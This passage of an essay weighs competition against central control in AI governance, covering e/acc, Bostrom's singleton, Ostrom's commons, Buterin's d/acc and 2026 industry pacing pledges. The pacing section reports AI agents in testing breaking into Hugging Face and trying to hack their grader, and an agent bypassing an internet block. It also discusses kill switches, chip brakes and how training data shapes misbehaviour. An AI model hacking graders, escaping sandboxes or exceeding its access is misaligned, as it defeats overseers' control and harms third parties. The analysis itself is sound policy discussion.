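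This is a good argument against ten-year plans, but the warden can steer without one. If he wants to keep the pond at 75 percent, he can count the fish every year and add or remove some. If he leaves it one point too high, next year it will be about two points too low, and he can correct that. A thermostat similarly keeps a room warm without any theory of the weather. So the argument favours small rules that somebody checks often and can reverse. Plenty of real regulation isn't like that, so the e/acc founders still have a point.

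They also argue that information is lost as it moves up a hierarchy. If each of five layers of officials passes on 80 percent of what matters, the top gets about a third of it. During China's Great Leap Forward, for example, local officials exaggerated their harvests because their superiors rewarded high figures. The state based its share of the grain on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

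The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained how prices avoid this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people everywhere use less of it, though few of them know about the mine. But prices carry information only about things somebody pays for. On the lake, the price of a fish reflects the cost of the filter but not the damage from the waste. An inspector with a test kit would learn more about the water than anyone could from fish prices.

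The third weakness is corruption at the top, which a hierarchy can't withstand because everything below depends on the top. If a crook takes over one of a hundred bakeries, people can buy bread elsewhere, but they can't if he runs the ministry of bread. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this complaint in November 2026 about a proposal to regulate the most advanced AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that the proposal's author had written pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expected big companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

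Finally, Verdon and bayeslord argue that planners suppress variety to make their job easier, and that in the long run a system that can adapt will outperform one that can't. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, got Soviet authorities to suppress genetics, and the subject didn't recover there until the 1960s. Geneticists in other countries carried on, and their results eventually made Lysenko's position impossible to defend. If he had controlled biology everywhere, showing that he was wrong would have taken much longer.

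These objections are strongest against a central authority that tries to decide everything. A rule that requires filters leaves the farmers free to experiment with feed, breeds and prices. Carlsmith, who is wary of central control, thinks that building bioweapons in your basement should be illegal and that regulating nuclear weapons is fine. He says that if the reasons behind those rules turn out to apply to AI, we should follow that reasoning.

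The founders' alternative is an archipelago of "network states", communities with different systems of government that compete for members and money. The founders expect several workable models to emerge. This would preserve variety and let people move between communities, much like the exit that Land prefers. But it doesn't deal with a community that pollutes the others or builds something dangerous to all of them.

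### The case for a singleton

Alexander's Gardener is an extreme kind of singleton. Bostrom, who introduced the word, says in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) that a singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government would qualify, as would a set of global norms with effective enforcement, so a singleton needn't be a tyranny or a machine.

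Nintil's contract needs a court with authority over the farmers. The case for a singleton begins with the point that each such remedy moves the problem up a level. If the farmers' country competes with others by relaxing its pollution laws, only something with authority over countries can end that trap.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one could be black, meaning an invention that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If anyone could make nuclear weapons at home, for example, our present world might not last long, because it has limited policing, weak global government and at least a few people who would like to kill everybody. Even if the chance of drawing a black ball were only one in a thousand per year, the chance of drawing one within a thousand years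 would be 63 percent.

Bostrom thinks that surviving a black ball of this kind could take extremely thorough surveillance and strong global government, though he knows how dangerous both would be. A dictatorship can end when the dictator dies, loses a war or looks bad compared with neighbouring countries. A world government would have no neighbours, so a bad one could last far longer than any tyranny in history.

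A superintelligent Gardener would escape some of the e/acc criticisms. Verdon and bayeslord complain that planners are limited to models people can understand, and the Gardener wouldn't be. But nobody could follow its reasoning well enough to notice that it had gone wrong, which makes the danger of a corrupt centre worse.

Whether installing a Gardener is worth the risk depends on what one expects to happen without it. Suppose a good Gardener is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. The table shows how likely the Gardener must be to turn out good for installing it to be the better bet.

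| What unchecked competition leaves | If a bad Gardener is as bad as extinction | If a bad Gardener is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any chance at all | More than 50% |
| 40 | More than 40% | More than 70% |

Alexander's argument is strong if competition will certainly destroy everything we value and nothing is worse than that. In that case, even a one percent chance of a good Gardener is worth taking. Nintil expects competition to leave much of what we value intact, so he would need a much higher chance. An immortal Stalin could also easily be worse than an empty universe, and that possibility matters as much to the choice as how destructive competition is.

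### When defeating Moloch means controlling everything

Carlsmith shares the fear that leads Alexander to the Gardener, and says that Yudkowsky, more than anybody, got him worried about AI. But he also worries about where the fear leads. He calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism", a basic distrust of nature and of intelligence as such. A deep atheist doesn't expect the world, or a very clever mind, to produce anything good unless somebody with good values makes it happen. Fear of Moloch extends this distrust to markets, evolution and every other kind of unplanned order.

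If nothing will go well by itself, the only safe arrangement seems to be for someone with the right values to control everything. Alexander draws this conclusion openly, writing that he would like humans, or something that respects them, to rule the universe. Yudkowsky's plan for survival is a "pivotal act", in which somebody uses AI to stop everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. He gives the example of burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, to indicate roughly how much power the act would take, not as a proposal. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

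He then points out that this ideal closely resembles what it is supposed to prevent. In a simple version of Yudkowsky's picture, an agent is a set of goals plus some amount of power, and nearly every clever agent wants more power. The paperclip machine that takes over the galaxy has done what a good agent would like to do, but with bad goals. People who hold this picture can't fault the machine for taking over, because they hoped to do the same for better ends.

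Ordinary moral opinion is more suspicious of power-seeking. If you hear that Bob is trying to get as much power as he can, you worry before you know what he wants it for, and you don't relax when he says he wants to do good. Carlsmith thinks that people learned this suspicion from long experience, especially in the twentieth century, and that checks and balances, individual rights and respect for different ways of life are partly responses to that experience. He sees that people can lose sight of all this when they think only about goals competing for power.

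A defender of Alexander can answer that checks and balances evolved among people of roughly equal strength and won't restrain a machine stronger than all of us. That seems right. But the people who would build a Gardener might be wrong about their own values, or about whether the machine shares them. If they take that possibility seriously, they have a selfish reason to want limits on the machine.

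Carlsmith leaves open which risks of tyranny are worth running against which threats, so he doesn't rule out ever seeking this much control. But he questions whether the choice is as stark as it looks, because agents differ in how much they want to rule. Someone whose wants are easily satisfied gains little from a second galaxy, and someone who cares only about the next ten years has no use for power after that. An agent might also accept power if it took no effort and raised no ethical problems, yet be unwilling to work to become a dictator. If we can build less ambitious AIs, we have less need for a Gardener to protect us from the others. Carlsmith considers the claim that clever minds will all seek power in dangerous ways one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, though he still finds the overall risk disturbingly high.

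He also criticizes the opposite extreme, asking whether people who side with whatever is strongest would still side with it when it puts people in camps. He thinks arguments about "top down" and "bottom up" usually express a mood, and that the answer depends on details.

Zvi, who argued in 2019 that Moloch hasn't won, now faces a practical version of Carlsmith's problem. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), he supports slowing down the most advanced AI. He concedes that this means letting some group of people chart part of the Earth's path, and that there are reasons to worry about it. His answer is to work out the best way to do it.

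### Governing a commons without a ruler

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent her career studying communities that had escaped traps like the one on the lake. Many economists had assumed that a shared pasture or fishery would be ruined unless a government ran it or somebody owned it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described people who had looked after such resources themselves, sometimes for centuries.

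In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Each family's hay therefore limited its herd, and anyone could check by counting cows. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they began listing the good spots and drawing lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Cheating was easy to detect without inspectors, because the man whose turn it was would be there to see another boat in his spot and had reason to complain.

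In her successful cases, everyone also knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users could help change the rules. The people who watched for cheating were users or answered to the users. A first offence usually brought a small fine, enough to remind the offender of the rule and reassure his neighbours that they weren't the only ones obeying. That reassurance mattered because most people will keep a burdensome rule if they believe that others keep it too. Ostrom's farmers had arranged to notice and punish the kind of defection that each of Alexander's fish farmers assumes will go unnoticed or unpunished.

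These findings count against Alexander's suggestion that only a Gardener works, and against the e/acc habit of treating the market as the only alternative to a planner. The villagers made rules and punished people instead of relying on prices.

But Ostrom's groups had between 50 and 15,000 members, who usually lived near one another and needed the resource to last. She also described failures, such as Bodrum, another Turkish fishery, where newcomers and larger boats overwhelmed the local fishermen. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which she wrote with four colleagues, lists several reasons why global resources are harder to manage than local ones. There are many more people from more different cultures, conditions change faster, and no state has to accept a treaty it dislikes. Villages can also copy better rules from one another, but the paper notes that we have only one globe to experiment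 with.

The leading AI companies resemble one of Ostrom's villages in some ways. There are perhaps a dozen of them, they watch each other closely, and engineers move between them. But their numbers could grow as the technology gets cheaper, and a small fine for a first offence would not be enough if that offence were a catastrophe.

### Strengthening the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered another middle way in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), a reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He favours rapid technological progress but thinks its direction matters, because some inventions help attackers and others help defenders. The Swiss could stay free without a protector partly because mountains are easy to defend. Buterin wants to build technology that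 gives defenders a similar advantage, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help readers recognise false claims.

The musical families were safe for about 115 years from an attacker who needed three times their wealth. If better defences raise the wealth an attacker needs to a hundred times theirs, the families are safe for about 480 years. Nobody has to stop competing or hand power to a Gardener. But the protection runs out unless defences keep improving, and it works only against harms that somebody can defend against.

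Buterin knows that a superintelligence might be too strong for this. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025) he suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI, and keeping an emergency brake in case liability isn't enough. The brake would reduce the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover every such chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

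The brake is an ingenious answer to Carlsmith's worry because it separates the power to stop from the power to steer. But chipmakers would have to build it into their chips, and governments would have to keep chips without it off the market. It would also gain only a year or two, and somebody would have to decide what to do next.

### When rivals slow down

A competitor's willingness to slow down depends partly on what it expects rivals to do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) describes a model of this from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how much winning is worth and how bad losing control would be: both racers pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

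A simpler version shows why these outcomes differ. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 and split it if they go at the same speed. If one paces itself and the other races, the racer takes the whole prize and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that ends the race and hurts both. If both race, the chance of disaster is 15 percent.

| Cost of disaster to each lab | Best choice if the rival paces | Best choice if the rival races |
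|---|---|---|
| Below 400 | Race | Race |
| 400 to 850 | Pace | Race |
| Above 850 | Pace | Pace |

In the top row, only an enforceable agreement helps, as on the lake. In the middle row, each lab would slow down if it were sure the other would too, so credible evidence could be enough. If the prize doubles, the limits between the rows also double, and a disaster that once made pacing sensible no longer does. President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, wins" matters because people who believe it will race despite much greater dangers.

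The events of 2026 give some idea of which row the AI companies think they are in.

#### From a dropped pledge to a letter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competitive pressure led a company that takes pride in its caution to give up a promise its rivals hadn't made, much as it leads a factory owner in Alexander's essay to stop paying higher wages.

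Anthropic's next pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too. The company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which, Scientific American reports, would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. A company in the middle row would say this, but so might a company that never expected to slow down, since it would give up nothing by promising. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, thinks that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep going at full speed.

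The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, released at the end of July, wanted the ability to slow the automation of AI research deliberately. According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* (2026), the letter's premises are that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that the industry might have to pace itself.

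Signing a letter takes little effort, so it can't show that anyone will give anything up. The letter fits Alexander's account very well, because in it people inside a trap say that they want to get out. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) similarly supports the letter while expressing fear that the two companies behind the technology are driven by market competition and the need to pay their debts. Still, an agreement has to start with somebody saying publicly that they would like one.

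#### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI gave up more by pausing. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. In August OpenAI paused some of its reward-based training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, says that it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

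On 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in tests.

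OpenAI gave up time and probably money to take these steps, though no law required them. This restraint contradicts the claim that competitors always sacrifice safety. But all these steps followed failures that OpenAI had found in its own systems, and a company has ordinary business reasons not to sell a product that breaks into other people's computers. Similarly, Alexander's coffee planter stops using a pesticide if his customers find out it makes them ill. Pausing would be harder if the product sold well and the danger fell on other people years later.

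#### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom", and that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

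He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Companies that agree to limit their output may break competition law, so an agreement between them would need government help. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, which The New Indian Express describes as an unresolved tension, since the United States would be slowing down while widening its lead. In the Leuven model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of disaster, and taking away its chips doesn't increase that fear.

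According to the same article, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax".

Such quick agreement among rivals is hard to reconcile with a trap in which nobody dares to move first, but there are less flattering explanations for it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the leading labs' wish to slow down may be sincere, but that a slowdown would also suit their strategy by giving them time to deal with imbalances that their own rapid progress creates. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares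 to the public. He adds that evaluators inside banks are effective because the government can punish the bank.

#### The accord and the hotline

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so "self-police" is the right term in the title of the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is close to the pact that fails in Alexander's lake example, except that all the important companies have signed.

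The evaluators' access is a small test of such promises. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment, and Anthropic did let evaluators in. But in December Zvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the labs had trade secrets to protect and found full access expensive and annoying. The commitment survived in a weaker form, which looks like the result of competitive pressure, though a gentler kind than Alexander describes.

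The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel doesn't limit what either side builds, but it may help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger, which would matter if they are in the middle row. Verifying a limit would be much harder. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air and under water but allowed underground tests, because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where it is answering users' questions.

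#### Since October

Competition among AI companies continued through the autumn. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released new models on 9 November and went public ten days later. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) described a "fragile consensus" for slowing down among people who hadn't agreed on what that meant or how to enforce it.

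On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect it better against theft and to improve its alignment. Whenever a new model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. He wanted the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model, so that AI does not build its successors without human involvement.

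Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays, with wide uncertainty around them:

| Measure | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI does nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

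The figures for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, but he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a negotiated agreement.

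Amodei thinks pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he places more hope in a "race to the top", which he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an objection to Alexander because it uses competition itself to spread a value. It works as long as recruits or customers care about the practice and can see it, as with shoppers who avoid sweatshop clothes.

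Zvi replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to join both races. He thinks that is not worth it if the top is still far from safe. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

Outsiders also can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk in an October filing. That makes the delay more likely to be real, since lying to investors is illegal. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay. Some of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy them for other reasons, but investors evidently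 didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

So the companies have slowed down a little, but not enough to lose their lead. This is roughly what Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* would predict when an industry has enough slack for some caution. It also fits Alexander, who never denied that competitors use slack while they have it. To tell the two views apart, we would need to see what a company does when caution would lose it first place.

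The record contains much less evidence about the e/acc case against control. Until the end of November, the slowdowns came from companies' own decisions, and no regulator had the power to halt training, so none could have misused it. Amodei's plan would give the government power to block the release, and even the training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this but expects contested judgments to be unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is so young. An accelerationist could agree that such judgments are unavoidable and conclude that officials therefore shouldn't have the power.

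### An accelerationist case for pacing

The writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) the day after Amodei's first essay, and O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reissued it on 22 September. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", sums up his position by adapting a soldiers' saying about not fumbling in a hurry. Rao had not joined accelerationism's opponents. Four days after the essay first appeared, he published a piece on effective altruists and AI safety with the subtitle "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

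An accelerationist could make a good argument along these lines. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, many countries stopped building nuclear power stations, and some closed the ones they had. Someone who wanted as much cheap electricity as possible by 2020 should have wanted the reactors of the 1970s to be safer, even if that meant building them more slowly. For the same reason, someone who wants AI to spread as fast as possible over thirty years could support a 60-day wait.

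Rao's essay shows that someone can support pacing without sharing Alexander's view of competition, though it doesn't show that many accelerationists agree with him. Noahpinion, Rao and Lifland could all support the same waiting period, but they would probably disagree about when to end it. Lifland wants to hold back the most dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which he expects to take many years. Someone who accepts a delay only because it leads to more speed later will want it to end as soon as what is lost by waiting outweighs the risk of a setback.

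## What the dispute means for how the two sides should argue

Rao and Lifland could support the same waiting period and want opposite things from it. Similarly, two people who disagree about slowing down AI may expect different futures, or they may expect the same future and feel differently about it. What they should say to each other depends on the source of their disagreement.

### Three diagnoses

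Yudkowsky thinks he and Verdon differ only in their values. In late 2023 he wrote that he could debate Verdon in theory but wasn't sure what they would debate, because they didn't seem to disagree about which actions would cause which outcomes. Zvi quoted this approvingly in a post about e/acc, but also mentioned surveys in which only about 15 percent of people with e/acc in their Twitter profiles accepted a future that kills everyone. So even if Yudkowsky is right about Verdon, the same isn't true of most of the people who call themselves Verdon's followers.

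In a comment under that post, a reader passed on a friend's nearly opposite view. The friend thinks the two sides want much the same things and differ mainly over whether markets make whatever takes part in them behave well. If they do, acceleration shouldn't be expected to produce an AI that kills everyone, because that would destroy an enormous amount of value. The friend calls e/acc a philosophy of "alignment by default". Truthdig similarly claims that the main difference is how dangerous each side thinks AI would be.

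Carlsmith observes that accelerationists differ among themselves, which suggests a third diagnosis, that the two sides disagree about both facts and values, in proportions that vary from person to person. Another reader of Zvi's post identified the zombie claim as a crux. It is a good example of a mixed disagreement, because Verdon welcomes machine successors on the expectation that they will be conscious.

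The table shows where four of the main figures stand. A dash means that the claim plays no real part in someone's case.

| Claim | Alexander | Land | Andreessen | Verdon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked competition destroys most of what people value | Yes | Yes | No | Only what is unfit |
| Markets will serve people even when machines can do all the work | No | No | Yes | Yes, if people adapt |
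| Competition will favour conscious minds | Fears not | – | – | Yes |
| A superintelligence could keep human values | Yes | No | – | – |
| People matter more than the growth of intelligence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A central authority could steer well | Possibly | No | No | No |
| People can change where the process goes | Yes | No | Yes | Says both |

Each diagnosis fits some pair of these men. Alexander and Andreessen both care about people but disagree about what markets will do to them, so their dispute is mostly factual. Alexander and Land expect much the same from markets and disagree mostly about whether people matter. Alexander and Verdon disagree about both questions. Andreessen and Verdon campaign together but disagree about whether people matter more than intelligence.

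### What each diagnosis calls for

Alexander and Andreessen should make forecasts. Each could write down what he expects to happen to household spending and labour's share of output over the next ten years, and which figures would change his mind. If Andreessen says that no fall in labour's share would worry him, then his optimism doesn't depend on the facts he cites, and Alexander has no reason to keep citing studies to him.

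More evidence won't bring people who differ only in values to agree, but they might still strike a bargain. Bostrom worked out part of one in a 2003 paper. The stars will burn for billions of years, so a civilization that starts to settle them ten million years late loses less than 1 percent of what it could have had, while one that goes extinct loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares only about filling the galaxy with minds should therefore accept a twenty-year pause if it cuts the risk even slightly, and most people who care about humanity would welcome that pause.

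Verdon could object that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk, or that it would never end because officials seldom give up power. These objections are reasonable, but they concern facts rather than values. Much of the apparent clash of values between him and the people he calls doomers may be a disagreement about how governments behave.

A bargain with Land is harder to imagine. A party to an agreement has to be able to keep it, and he thinks nobody controls the process he sides with.

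When a dispute mixes facts and values, people have to separate them first. It helps to ask each person whether they would still want this future if their opponent's forecast were right, and whether their opponent would want it if their own forecast were right. Verdon says that a world with less consciousness would be worse, so if his opponent forecasts a galaxy of unconscious machines, his answer to the first question should be no. Land's would be yes. Someone who confuses the two men will either offer Land evidence that can't change his mind or stop arguing with Verdon when evidence could still change his.

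### Verdon against Leahy

The best-known public debate between the two sides is a three-hour one between Verdon and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released it in February 2024. *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) lists chapters on whether any technology should be banned, on growth versus value, and on "is" versus "ought". According to MLST, the Society Library, which charts the arguments in public debates, made a map of this one.

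In *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer paraphrased the exchange about "is" and "ought", warning that the conversation was chaotic. Verdon asked Leahy how his values could be anything other than growth. Leahy said that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon replied that he liked friendship because evolution had hard-coded it into people, and Leahy accused him of mixing up "is" and "ought".

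Verdon offered his fact about evolution as an answer to a question about what Leahy valued. The viewer overlooks this in calling the accusation a debating trick against someone who had only stated a fact. The fact answers the question only if we should value whatever evolution was "aiming" at when it gave us friendship, and Leahy was objecting to that assumption. The same reasoning would apply to Verdon, since evolution presumably also explains why he finds growth exciting, and he doesn't take that as a reason to stop being excited.

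Leahy also asked whether e/acc should want to collapse the false vacuum. Some physicists think that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and that if it ever dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything. Leahy asked because Verdon had said that e/acc was about maximizing free energy. The viewer called the question bad faith, because any goal looks absurd when pushed to the extreme. Someone who replied to the viewer thought that Leahy hadn't understood Verdon's position and needed the answer to understand it.

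The question is a fair way to find out whether Verdon wants growth for its own sake or as a sign of something else, and the answer should have set the topic for the next hour. Zvi, who watched the whole debate and took timestamped notes, records in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only final values. If so, the two men had a factual question to discuss, which was how closely growth tracks the things Verdon cares about and when they might diverge.

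Leahy also skipped a step in his argument near the end. By the viewer's account, he argued that if you keep rolling dice, and never plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, you eventually roll death. This is true. If each new technology carries a 3 percent chance of disaster, fifty of them together carry a 78 percent chance. But if people learn from each roll and halve the risk every time, the total risk stays just under 6 percent however long they continue. So "we will roll death" is a forecast about people who never learn, and Leahy needed another premise to conclude that "we should act now".

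Verdon accepted that institutions needed improving but thought it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be, which was probably his best question, though the viewer thought it one of his worst arguments. Someone who says "not yet" is predicting that there will be a warning and enough time to respond to it. The viewer believes this because he expects AI to improve gradually, while the person who replied to him thinks there would be no second chance. Leahy's whole case depended on this disagreement, but neither he nor Verdon got far with it.

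Zvi thinks the speakers' pictures of the world were remarkably similar, except for a few differences that change the important decisions. His main complaint is that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones, often within minutes, and would say that the modest claim was all he was asking for. The day after the debate came out, Verdon said in a discussion he held on X, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), that a healthy economy converges on the cultures and technologies that "will benefit us most and will engender maximal growth". In the debate, Leahy had spent a good part of three hours trying to separate what benefits us from what maximizes growth.

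The debate seems to have changed few minds. The viewer's opinion of AI risk stayed the same and their opinion of Leahy fell, while the person who replied thought Leahy had been right about everything.

### Verdon's other exchanges

In *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira describes an earlier argument he had with Verdon, bayeslord and other accelerationists on X in September 2023. Shapira expects AI to destroy humanity soon. He says his opponents thought this unlikely because it would break the rule that speeding up new technology always has the highest expected value.

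The reverse mistake is to infer "the bad outcome won't happen" from "this is good". An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A technology with a 90 percent chance of a gain of 10 and a 10 percent chance of a loss of 1,000 has an expected value of −91. You need the probability of disaster to calculate the expected value, so you can't use the expected value to show that the probability is low.

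Shapira's opponents would probably put their argument better than he does. They could say that people predicted disaster from many earlier technologies and were nearly always wrong, so the opponents start with a low estimate of the risk from AI. This is an ordinary forecast from past cases, and Shapira can answer it by arguing that AI is unlike the earlier cases. The Doom Debates chapter titles suggest that the speakers spent much of their time on such questions, including whether AI would improve itself in a runaway loop and when a tool becomes an agent.

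Verdon's interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, recorded at a conference in Berkeley, contains the clearest example of the usual slide from saying that progress is inevitable to implying that it is good. Verdon links progress to the second law of thermodynamics and says, "so it's inevitable, but it's also the process that gave rise to us". He later asks why anyone would stop now. If progress is inevitable, there is no point in asking, and the fact that the process gave rise to us doesn't show that its next stage will be good for us.

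Hsu, who is sympathetic to Verdon, then made the critics' case for them. He imagined someone who accepts that machines will be much better than humans but says that nothing could compensate him for the loss of humanity. Verdon answered that evolution selects for wanting one's genes to persist, and that we should try to look at the whole contest from outside it. As in the friendship exchange, the critic stated a value and Verdon explained where it came from.

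The rest of Verdon's answer is more useful because it makes predictions. He thinks people who stay biological and unchanged will gradually become less fit and die out, while others will alter their genes or merge with machines. He expects all these paths to be tried. Alexander could accept nearly all of this and ask what happens to the people who don't want to change. Verdon also says he hopes for a symbiosis between people and machines, and he sees the greatest danger as one company or country having far more capable AI than everyone else. A critic could dispute both points without mentioning thermodynamics.

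In March 2026 Verdon debated Buterin on a podcast from the crypto arm of Andreessen's firm. This time the programme's own summary slides between description and advice. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* sums up e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward", where "the only path" sounds like a description but "go faster" is advice. It sums up Buterin's position as a call to accelerate carefully or risk losing control. That at least includes the outcome he wants to avoid, so a listener can ask how likely it is. According to a16z crypto, the two men also discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, which they would need to settle before deciding how fast to go.

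### Hyperstition

Land's group at Warwick invented the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps make itself real. The idea resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy, an established concept that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948. For example, a sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money.

Verdon applies this to AI. He told Hsu that brains steer towards the future they predict, so people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely, and the probability would fall if they stopped thinking about it. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), a conversation with the musician Grimes, he treats the "doomer mind virus" as harmful in itself. He told listeners on X that he had seen friends of friends in effective altruism and related circles become depressed, and that some of them had taken their own lives.

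If a prediction works like this, one can ask whether making it does harm, as well as whether it is true. This helps explain why some accelerationists answer a pessimist's argument by telling him to stop. Verdon says he asks worried people at parties whether they have an anxiety disorder, though he adds that he is joking.

Some evidence supports him. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about artificial general intelligence, had probably done more than anyone to speed it up, partly by getting people like Altman interested. Language models may also pick up bad behaviour from gloomy stories about AI in their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on different amounts of text about AI that behaves well or badly. More text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more on the researchers' tests, and more text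 about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misbehaviour from 45 percent to 9 percent.

Verdon also argues that people who study dangerous things end up creating them, citing virus research and the training of AI models for cybersecurity. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support, since the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills at the time. But a model that is good at ordinary programming will be fairly good at hacking whether or not anyone tests it, and customers will pay a great deal for good programming.

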